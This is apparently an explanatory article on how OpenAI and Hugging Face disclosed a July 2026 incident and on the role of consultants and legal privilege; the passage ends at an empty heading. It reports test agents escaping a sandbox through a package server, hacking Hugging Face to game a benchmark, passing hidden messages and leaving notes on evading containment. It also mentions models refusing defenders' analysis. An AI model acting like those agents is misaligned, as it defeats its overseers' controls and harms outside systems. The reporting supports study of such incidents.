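# Staged disclosure by AI companies after security incidents: preliminary statements, external reviews and promised technical reports

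## What staged disclosure is, and the incident that made it an issue

Staged disclosure means telling the public about an incident in instalments while the investigation continues. Companies have handled data breaches this way for years, and AI developers now do the same when a model being tested escapes its environment or damages someone else's systems. The best-documented case is from July 2026. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke out of a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and into the live systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 16 and September 25, the two companies and a small group of outside researchers published about ten accounts of what had happened, ranging from a few sentences to 38 pages.

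The company responsible usually begins by privately notifying the people and organisations whose systems or data the incident affected, so that they can change passwords or fix a vulnerability before the news spreads. It then issues a preliminary statement, its first public account of the incident, before its investigation is complete. Updates add to that statement or correct it. The technical report is the company's own full written account of the incident, its causes and its remedies, and the company may promise it weeks before it exists. The work can continue after the report is published. A month after its technical report, OpenAI was still reviewing what its models had done online and privately notifying more organisations.

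Outsiders usually join while the company is still investigating. An external advisor is an outside firm, such as a security consultancy, that a company hires to help it or its lawyers investigate. The advisor reports its findings to the client. If the work is for lawyers, it may also be covered by legal privilege, which can keep it out of court. OpenAI used CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, in this role. An independent investigation is a review by outsiders who publish findings under their own name. Its independence depends largely on its scope, meaning the dates, systems and questions the investigators may cover, and on whether the company has a redaction right, which lets it remove non-public information from the report before publication. Two nonprofits carried out an investigation of this kind at OpenAI: METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which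 works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety and security decisions.

### Why the facts arrive in instalments

Responding to an intrusion means detecting it, containing it, reconstructing what the intruder did, and working out who or what was behind it (attribution). These jobs overlap and finish at different times.

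Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it had finished investigating. The company reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its monitoring had flagged the break-in, and that it had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system). It had also used AI tools to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which cut the time needed to reconstruct the attack from days to hours. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not yet know which model the agents ran on or whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

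For several days, OpenAI did not know that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. On July 19 a monitoring alert led its staff to agents misusing systems on its research network. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it had no indication at that point of any connection with Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder, which is how OpenAI discovered its responsibility. The programmer Willison (2026) picked this out as a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI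 told the public on July 21.

OpenAI could not have given a complete account of its response on July 21 because it was still containing the incident. Its staff reported that all work with the family of models at fault had been shut down by July 23, and the company stopped training and running the main model on July 25. It then found another saved version from the same family, which it shut down on July 29.

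After an incident with an AI model, investigators also have to explain why the model behaved as it did, which is slower work. Much of the evidence is in transcripts, each of which records one agent's run, including its actions and, where included, its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Investigators may have to read many transcripts and then trace the behaviour back to the training that encouraged it. METR acknowledges that such a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported, while a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

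Accounts of what the agents were after show how far an early explanation can shift. In a reconstruction quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also changed its view of the incident. It explained on a running page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it had first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem but had since come to see it as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a task by means their developers did not intend.

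So a company has good reasons to wait, but also good reasons to speak before all the facts are known. Hugging Face used its first notice to advise users to replace their access tokens, which would have been much less useful advice in August. OpenAI (2026) said in its preliminary statement of July 21 that it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what current models can do. Staging lets a company speak early and publish the details later. But it suits a company with something to hide just as well. A reader with only a short first statement cannot tell whether a fact is missing because nobody knows it yet or because the company would rather not publish it.

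### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks by academic researchers. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. To find the upper limit of its models' abilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. Agents in the sandbox could still fetch software packages through an internal server, and they escaped through that server.

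Two models took part in the incident. The internal research model, called HPIM in METR's report, drove most of it. This model was unreleased, and only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to the public but ran with reduced safeguards in the test. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, then gave it tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report.

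Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8 some of them reached the public internet through the package server. They also used the server to leave one another messages, although each was supposed to be working alone. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, about 700 of which later took part in the attack. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the rest.

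Agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to enter the company's production systems, the live machines behind its service, on July 11, and they were active there until July 13. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, and they downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions. Its count starts on July 9, presumably because it drew on logs from a rented sandbox that the agents had taken over and worked from before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

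The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and that the only customer content it found the agents had reached was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's later list also includes private files from CyberGym, a related test, and it is unclear whether the two descriptions cover the same material. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

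No human directed any of this, and the agents gained nothing by it. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. Meanwhile, the agents had also turned to OpenAI's own research network, which set off the July 19 alert. When the technical report came out, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one of the company's teams had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May.

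### The disclosures, July to September

Complaints about the pace of disclosure began within three days of OpenAI's first statement. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. The same day, July 24, OpenAI said it would publish a technical report once its review was complete, but gave no date. A slightly later version of the promise, reproduced in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* by the blogger thezvi, added "in the coming weeks".

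Hugging Face published its own long account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), 11 days after its first notice. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its preliminary statement, and the METR and Redwood investigation came out the same day. The September update, reported in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*, included activity well beyond Hugging Face.

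| Date (2026) | Who | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | First notice of an intrusion by AI agents, source unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Preliminary statement: its models were responsible |
| July 24 | OpenAI, as Forlini reported | Promise of a technical report, without a date |
| July 27 | Hugging Face | Technical timeline of the intrusion |
| July 28 | OpenAI | Update on the models and on other services they had used |
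| July 29 | OpenAI | Update naming CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research |
| August 5 | OpenAI, as Willison recounted | Talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Technical report |
| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues | Independent investigation for METR and Redwood Research |
| September 25 | OpenAI, as MeriTalk reported | Notices to dozens of other organisations |

These dates raise three questions. The first is what a company can responsibly publish in the first days, what has to wait, and whether later instalments fill in the earlier ones or overturn them. The second is what consultants, independent researchers and board committees add, and in particular whether they bring out anything the company would not have published anyway. The third concerns OpenAI's promise of July 24, which had no public deadline. OpenAI kept it 33 days later, but whether such a promise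 is enough to hold a company to account is disputed.

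## The first statement and the updates that followed

### From an unknown intruder to OpenAI's statement

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing who was behind it. The company said an intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. It had found no tampering with public content or its published software, but it was still checking for effects on partners and customers. It also said the intruder had used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes users' uploads, then spread across internal systems over a weekend. By then the company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

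Hugging Face said that it did not know which model had powered the attack, but suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong, as a developer had been testing its own models with their safeguards reduced. The error did little harm because the company's practical advice did not depend on which model was used. Commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards cannot distinguish a defender who pastes in attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face had switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and it advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need one.

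The public learned only later, mostly from OpenAI's technical report, what had prompted each of the company's steps that week. Hugging Face's notice prompted the customer inquiry of July 17. The July 19 alert came from a monitoring tool that had flagged unusual requests to the systems that manage identities on the research network. Responders traced the requests to an ExploitGym run. In the first hours of July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages.

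Later that day, the stolen credentials were matched to ones Hugging Face had already replaced, which suggested a possible connection. Little doubt remained after Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents stored their files.

OpenAI went public the next day. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article based on a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the start of the intrusion on July 11. For about nine of those days, OpenAI did not know it had anything to tell. That was a serious failure of monitoring, but OpenAI disclosed the incident within about a day of finding out. The blogger thezvi gives OpenAI some credit for the speed, though not much, because Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities and OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet. thezvi gives more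 credit for a July 20 disclosure about an internal deployment that OpenAI had shut down after the model got out of its sandbox, because OpenAI was under much less pressure to make it.

### The statement of July 21

OpenAI's headline was about partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote more directly on social media, "We had a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

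In the statement, OpenAI accepted that its models had carried out the break-in. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model", and said it had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. It wrote that the models had escaped through a zero-day (a flaw previously unknown to the software's maker) in a package server, then used stolen credentials and further zero-days to run code on Hugging Face's servers. As for motive, OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

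OpenAI called its findings preliminary near the top of its statement and promised more when the investigation was complete, but it did not say which findings were firm and which might change. Several matching pieces of evidence from two companies supported the conclusion that OpenAI's models were responsible. The explanation of the models' goals was much less certain, and the METR and Redwood investigators later revised it. Hugging Face had been more careful on July 16, when it specified which facts it was uncertain about.

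One sentence was misleading even given what OpenAI knew at the time. Right after describing how the models had run code on Hugging Face's servers, the company wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the activity the team discovered on July 19 was the agents' misuse of OpenAI's own research network. In its technical report, OpenAI treats that misuse as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI had learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public notice.

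OpenAI said it was publishing early to help defenders, but they got less from its statement than from Hugging Face's notice five days earlier. OpenAI's statement explained that a package server can become a way out of a sandbox, and that models can find new routes into live systems without seeing the source code. It didn't name the package server, so companies using the same product had no reason to check their own. OpenAI had a good excuse for this omission, because the vendor was still working on a patch and naming the product would have told attackers where to look. Much of the remaining advice was an invitation to apply for OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which lets security teams use its models with fewer restrictions. The attribution was probably the most useful thing OpenAI published that day, because until then readers of Hugging Face's notice had to reckon with an unidentified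 attacker who was still at large.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI had not told the public what data the models had reached, how long they had had access, or which software contained the flaw. The two companies also seemed to be describing different break-ins, since Hugging Face had written about a malicious dataset and OpenAI about stolen credentials and a zero-day. Both descriptions were right, but a reader in July could not have worked out from the two statements how they fit together. The agents had found exposed user credentials that let them write to the platform, and they had got in by publishing a dataset built to exploit its processing software.

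OpenAI also left out when it had learned of its own role. It knew the date on July 21, because the alert and the credential match had both happened in the previous two days, and neither date needed weeks of forensic work to establish. Yet *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the date as unknown on July 29, and OpenAI did not give it until August 5. Its lawyers may have wanted every date checked first, or the company may not have wanted to draw attention to how late it had noticed. Either way, the usual defence of staged disclosure, that the facts are not yet known, does not apply here.

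### The open questions of July 24

Three days after the statement, Forlini reported on a table in which Penligent, an AI cybersecurity company, listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had not yet disclosed. OpenAI's statement and Hugging Face's notice together had already disclosed much of this in part. The table below compares Penligent's questions, slightly reworded, with what the two companies had published by then and what they added by August 5.

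| Question | Public by July 24 | Added by August 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable model | The unnamed model was an internal research prototype |
| What was the assigned task? | ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability | Agents had faced impossible tasks in training since May |
| How did the model leave OpenAI's environment? | Through a zero-day in an unnamed package server | The server was Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog |
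| Why did it target Hugging Face? | It inferred that test solutions might be there | Supporting evidence from the agents' logs |
| How did it enter Hugging Face? | A malicious dataset, stolen credentials and zero-days | A step-by-step account of two routes in |
| What did it access? | Some internal datasets and credentials | Five customer datasets, search metadata, an internal database and some source code |
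| Did it alter the public model supply chain? | Hugging Face had found no sign of this | The agents had write access, but no altered software had shipped |
| Are technical details of the exploits available? | Only in outline | Yes, for the Hugging Face side |

The completely unanswered questions were about the models' behaviour and OpenAI's oversight. Schulman asked whether the top-level agent had been aware of the hacking and how it had rationalised its actions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how failures in its internal controls might have allowed the incident.

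Hugging Face could not settle these matters from its own logs, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's statement, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that by July 25 he was asking for "radical transparency". He wanted OpenAI to release the agents' records for researchers to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

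OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met journalists on July 23 and said the company was still investigating. OpenAI had written that the models responsible "included" GPT-5.6 Sol and the pre-release model. When Fortune asked about this, Brockman stressed that the company had mentioned two models out of "a combination". Forlini reasonably concluded that there might be others. OpenAI put the number of models responsible at two in its technical report a month later.

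### What reporters published first

The press published the dates that OpenAI had left out. *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (Reuters, 2026), which drew on people familiar with the investigation and on Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, put the agent's escape attempt at around July 9 and the intrusion at July 11 to 13. It reported that OpenAI had realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face's notice, and that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Its sources also described notes that an agent had left in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping the company's constraints.

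An OpenAI spokeswoman said this reporting contained "several inaccuracies", but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. She may have meant two dates that differ in OpenAI's later report. Agents had first reached the internet on July 8, a day earlier than Reuters' approximate date for the escape attempt, and the companies had first been in contact about the incident through the customer inquiry of July 17, not around July 20. Both differences are small, and the central claim, that OpenAI had not noticed for days, was correct. If these were the errors she had in mind, she could have corrected them in two sentences. Her general denial cast doubt on the whole story and gave readers nothing to check. In its next post, OpenAI acknowledged that "speculative details" were circulating but again corrected none of them.

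Other reporting described earlier warnings and incidents. The Financial Times, in a passage that thezvi quotes, reported that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. An anonymous OpenAI employee told the journalist Harry Booth that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post about the notes that Reuters described, called for more details and suggested that this earlier episode might be more concerning than the attack.

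Mistakes also spread in press coverage. ITPro, summarising Reuters, wrongly dated the escape from the test environment to between July 11 and 13, which were the dates of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Any editor could have caught the error if OpenAI had published an account with dates.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction and its corrections

The July 27 timeline from Hugging Face was the first account with enough detail for outsiders to study the attack. OpenAI contributed to the timeline, which ran to 23 printed pages. Hugging Face had matched the logs from the agents' outside sandbox against records from its own platform. The summary that Schneier reproduces dates the actions Hugging Face could recover to the minute, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. It marks its claims about the agents' reasoning as inference, with phrases such as "we believe".

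*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) notes that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its credential and key stores, but the agents still got into one object that held 136 keys. The agents also obtained permission to change software, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped to users. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, told Forlini that the agents had set every destructive cloud command to run only as a simulation.

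Hugging Face then had to correct the document at least three times. The most urgent correction concerned Modal, a cloud computing company that Hugging Face had named as the infrastructure provider for the agents' base, which readers could easily take to mean that the agents had hacked Modal as well. On July 28 Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published an endpoint without authentication (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Modal explained in a post that the customer's application was built to run code submitted by anyone on the internet, and that the agents' code had stayed inside that customer's container. On July 29 Hugging Face clarified in its text that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure.

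Dubach traced two further changes. In one, Hugging Face distinguished the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents had spent inside its systems. In the other, on July 30, it clarified that the academics behind ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test. It added that an unknown third party had set up the program on Modal and labelled it CyberGym, although the real CyberGym has no such open endpoint.

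The same edit weakened a claim about customer data. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian preserved the earlier wording, which said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets". Schneier copied the later wording, which says only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to those challenges. Both versions count five datasets, but Hugging Face no longer states as fact what they contained, and its reassurance to customers had rested partly on that.

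Forlini described the Modal edit as quiet, and for an ordinary reader it was. But Hugging Face keeps its blog on GitHub, which records and dates every change to a file, so Dubach could compare the versions. The corrections were public, but someone who had read the timeline on July 27 and repeated its claim about the datasets would not have known to look for them.

### OpenAI's updates and the Black Hat talk

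On July 28, OpenAI added seven bullet points above its original statement. It named Artifactory as the software the models had exploited. JFrog had by then released a fixed version, and its release notes listed eight vulnerabilities. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They had used one account as a relay and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said its models had entered "a few" more accounts during other evaluations, but that it had found nothing else of comparable severity.

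Another bullet point was accurate but easy to misread. OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had been involved, and that what it had called a pre-release model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The first claim left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved but already on sale. Forlini reported the statement as meaning that none of the models involved were intended for the public.

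On July 29 OpenAI named its outside reviewers. A week later, in a post about two incidents at outside testing organisations, OpenAI (2026) said they were separate from the Hugging Face incident and that it would keep posting updates about Hugging Face on the original incident page. On August 25, the day before the technical report, that page still had no dated entry after July 29.

OpenAI gave its next update on August 5, when the safety researcher Eric Wallace and the security engineer Michael Dalton spoke at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Their account began on May 7, two months before the attack. According to the timeline that Willison built from the video, an agent in a training run received an impossible task on May 8, attacked Artifactory without success, and discovered that it could write files there. Other agents began leaving messages there too. On May 26 agents got Artifactory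 to fetch outside content for them, and on June 26 they found a zero-day that let them run commands on it. By July 4 they had overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the credentials, deleted the messages and patched the flaw. Four days later the agents were communicating again, this time through folder names.

This account differed from OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, which described a single escape during a test. OpenAI's security staff had dealt with the July outage more than two weeks before that statement and had found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. By July 21 they knew about the episode, though they may not have connected it with Hugging Face.

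Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote that the company had accepted the conference's invitation because it was important to share what had happened and what it had learned. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, pointed out that companies typically publish such details in a blog post or a written report. A talk is harder to check and easier to misreport. Forlini relied on another outlet's account of the session and dated the agents' entry into Hugging Face to July 9, two days too early. Willison could not tell whether the run that began on May 7 was for training or evaluation, and dated OpenAI's customer inquiry to July 16, whereas the technical report gives July 17. These problems are minor, but readers had to wait three more weeks for an official text that could settle them.

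### What makes an update trustworthy

Readers who return to an incident page need to know what has changed since their last visit. Dating each entry lets them compare what a company wrote with what it could have known at the time. A visible correction alerts people who have already acted on the earlier version or repeated it. Keeping the old wording available lets anyone judge whether the company fixed an error or softened an embarrassing admission. Dubach similarly argues that a changing account is not in itself a sign of failure, but that changing the claims silently would be a failure.

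OpenAI dated its updates and kept its original text, apart from an undated paragraph about the coming report at the top of the page. It was weaker at labelling corrections. It presented its reclassification of the "pre-release" model as extra information, and it didn't change the sentence about discovering the activity internally. Hugging Face made more corrections, and made them faster, but it changed the text in place. A short dated note at the top of its timeline, with a link to the edit history, would have met all three conditions with little effort.

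Microsoft is the best-known example of a company that failed to correct its account of an incident. In July 2023 it disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into email accounts, including those of senior US officials. They had used a stolen signing key, a secret code that let them forge proof of identity. That September Microsoft said they had probably taken the key from a diagnostic file that ended up on a less protected network after a system crash in 2021, although the company had found no such file containing the key.

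The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents, described the delayed correction in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft acknowledged to the Board in November 2023 that its explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key was inaccurate. It did not amend the public version until March 12, 2024, when the Board was finishing its review and had asked repeatedly about a correction. For about four months, customers deciding how far to trust Microsoft's systems were relying on an explanation the company knew was inaccurate. The Board faulted Microsoft for the delay and noted that the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

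Microsoft published the faulty explanation almost two months after its first disclosure, as the outcome of a long technical investigation, so more time does not guarantee accuracy. A government panel had to press the company to correct it. Nobody with comparable powers was reading OpenAI's and Hugging Face's posts on the public's behalf in July 2026, although Modal had a commercial reason to complain and did so within about a day.

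### Speaking early or speaking accurately

One argument for early disclosure is that it lets people protect themselves while they still can, as Hugging Face's users could by replacing their access tokens. It also allows people outside the company to add what they know. Modal could correct the timeline only because it was public, and Modal knew more about its customer's application than either of the companies investigating. Silence also doesn't stop information from coming out. Between July 21 and August 5, reporters and anonymous employees supplied much of what the public learned about OpenAI's conduct, some of it slightly wrong.

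Early disclosure also has risks, because a first statement reaches more people than its correction. Modal spent at least a day answering for a break-in that had not happened. Hugging Face's earlier wording about the five datasets kept circulating after the company withdrew it. A mistaken early explanation of why a model misbehaved may do more lasting damage, since other developers may change their own training and monitoring in response. Accurate details can also be dangerous. If OpenAI had named Artifactory on July 21, it would have pointed attackers to a flaw that other companies could not yet patch.

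These arguments mostly concern different kinds of fact, so they conflict less than they seem to. People need to know quickly who is affected, what they should do, and who was responsible, if that is known. Companies can often establish these things within days, and in July the two companies largely got them right. The claims they had to revise were mostly about causes, motives and the exact reach of the intrusion, as was the claim Microsoft had to revise. A company can hold such claims back for a while, or publish them with the evidence and a plain statement of doubt, without putting anyone at risk. It can publish the dates of its own discoveries immediately. On July 21 OpenAI withheld one such date, although it already knew it, and gave a motive that it later had to revise.

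## Security consultants and lawyers in the review

OpenAI said in its July 24 statement that "external advisors", whom it did not name, were helping with its review of the incident. How much their involvement should reassure readers about the company's account depends on what such advisors do and who gets to read their conclusions.

### What a consultancy does after a breach

A security consultancy's first job is to preserve evidence. Systems often overwrite their logs (automatic records of what each machine and account did) eventually, and the contents of a machine's memory disappear when someone restarts it. Repairs can destroy evidence too, because cleaning a compromised machine usually means wiping it and reinstalling everything, so investigators try to copy the data first. When OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on July 5, its staff preserved the server's storage before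 bringing a rebuilt version online.

The investigators then compare records from different systems to work out how the intruder got in, which accounts it used and what it reached. They check the result against what the company's own staff believe. This check matters most for claims that something did not happen. For example, OpenAI confirmed that an agent had swapped a trusted software image for one it controlled, but found no evidence that any other workload had run it. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete the logs were, which a consultant can judge. Consultants also advise on urgent repairs to shut the intruder out and slower ones that should prevent another break-in.

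### CrowdStrike's role at OpenAI

When OpenAI named CrowdStrike on July 29, it said it had been working with advisors since early in its response. It said their task was to validate its understanding of what the models had done on its own and Hugging Face's networks, and of how other organisations were affected.

In its technical report a month later, OpenAI mentioned CrowdStrike twice and described its role differently each time. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged advisors, including CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings" and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. Ten pages later, it listed CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning its outside lawyers. The descriptions don't conflict, because a consultant can do both kinds of work. But OpenAI gave only the purpose of the engagement and did not specify which findings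 CrowdStrike had checked, which logs it had seen, or whether it had disagreed with anything.

CrowdStrike does not appear to have published any findings. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, discussed the incident in a conference keynote in early September, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026). Kurtz argued that Hugging Face escaped worse harm because the agents were only trying to pass their test, and that its defences deserved no credit. He said the real problem was that the attackers had the most advanced AI and the defenders did not. CrowdStrike launched a product to close that gap the same day. The quoted remarks read as a sales pitch built on a well-known case, and the article does not mention CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI.

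CrowdStrike and OpenAI also do business with each other. Three months before the incident, CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026) announced that OpenAI had selected the firm for its trusted-access programme and that CrowdStrike's main platform already used OpenAI models. On September 2, a week after the technical report, CrowdStrike (2026) announced an expanded partnership that covers security for OpenAI's coding agents. The announcement quotes OpenAI's president and does not mention the investigation.

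OpenAI should have mentioned its relationship with CrowdStrike when it named the firm, because people who cannot see the work have to rely on the firm's reputation. The relationship does not show that CrowdStrike went easy on OpenAI. A large security firm will have ties to many large technology companies, and it risks its reputation if it misses something.

### Why companies hire consultants through lawyers

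Lawyers commonly direct this kind of investigation in the United States. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites CrowdStrike's figure that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Insurers have encouraged the practice. One investigator interviewed for the paper said that the emergency number on a cyberinsurance policy often goes straight to a law firm.

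The main advantage of involving lawyers in the review is legal privilege, which in US law takes two forms. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to an expert whom the lawyer needs in order to give that advice, under a principle from a 1961 ruling about an accountant. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If either applies, the people suing normally cannot obtain the material in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

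In a typical case, a company that suspects a break-in calls a law firm. The company, the law firm and a consultancy then sign a contract that puts the consultancy under the lawyers' direction. The consultants report to the lawyers, who pass on what the company needs to know. If customers later sue and ask for the findings, the company claims privilege. A judge then decides whether the consultants were helping the lawyers or doing work that the company would have needed anyway. Judges look at who hired, paid and supervised the consultants, what the contract covered, what the report contains, and how many people received it.

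Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the people suing can usually still get the logs. A company can also lose privilege by showing privileged material to outsiders. It has a reason to keep even a consultant's favourable findings private, because publishing some of them could help its opponents obtain the rest.

OpenAI's two descriptions of CrowdStrike's job would have opposite effects on a claim of legal privilege. Courts have tended to treat finding out how a breach happened, and recommending ways to prevent another, as ordinary business work. OpenAI's introduction describes something close to that. The other description, "retained to assist counsel", supports a claim of privilege. Naming the consultant in public can weaken such a claim. In a 2019 case, a court counted it against the insurer Dominion Dental that, to reassure customers, it had publicised its hiring of a leading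 security firm, though most courts have not mentioned this factor. OpenAI did not state in its report whether it considers CrowdStrike's work privileged, but it had good reason to expect lawsuits, and its lawyers would probably have wanted to be able to claim privilege.

### The Capital One ruling

The US bank Capital One had to hand over its consultant's report even though it had followed standard practice. In 2019 it discovered that someone had stolen personal data on 100 million of its customers. It had kept the security consultancy Mandiant on contract since 2015 so that it could respond quickly to an incident. The day after the discovery, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and within days the three had signed an agreement that put Mandiant under the lawyers' direction. That September, Mandiant gave Debevoise a report containing a timeline of the breach, an analysis of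 which controls had failed and a list of repairs. Customers sued the bank and asked to see the report.

In May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld that order on June 25 in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. The court considered only work-product protection and applied a two-part test. First, the bank had to have faced a real likelihood of litigation when Mandiant prepared the report, which nobody disputed. Second, the bank had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit.

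Capital One failed on the second part of the test. The services in the new agreement were the same as those in a contract that Mandiant had signed in January 2019, months before the bank discovered the breach. An addendum included some testing of the bank's systems, but this did not change the court's view. The bank first paid Mandiant from funds it classed as "business critical" and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled the cybersecurity payments as legal expenses. The report also went to the board, the bank's regulators, its outside auditor and dozens of employees. Capital One argued that an ordinary business investigation would have focused on repairs, but the court found too little evidence that such an investigation would have produced a different report.

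The ruling required Capital One to give the report to the customers' lawyers under a protective order, which limits what they can do with it, so the report did not become public. The court still allowed for privileged investigations, and suggested that companies use different vendors, contracts or teams for legal and business work. In 2015 another court had protected an investigation for the retailer Target's lawyers because Target had run a separate one for business purposes. Courts have continued to reach different results since 2020. In 2021 one refused to protect a consultant's report for the retailer Rutter's, while another protected IBM's work for the hotel group Marriott.

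The day after the ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) told companies that they could take steps to improve their chances of protecting future reports. Schwarcz and colleagues found that many lawyers had since become more cautious. They chose consultants who had never worked for the client, showed the findings to fewer people, and wrote contracts that presented the work as legal support. Privilege aside, a company may want a new consultant because a firm that helped run its defences may play down its own failures. But a new consultant has to learn the company's systems while the incident is still going on. As a simpler precaution, many lawyers told consultants not to write a report.

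### What happens to written findings

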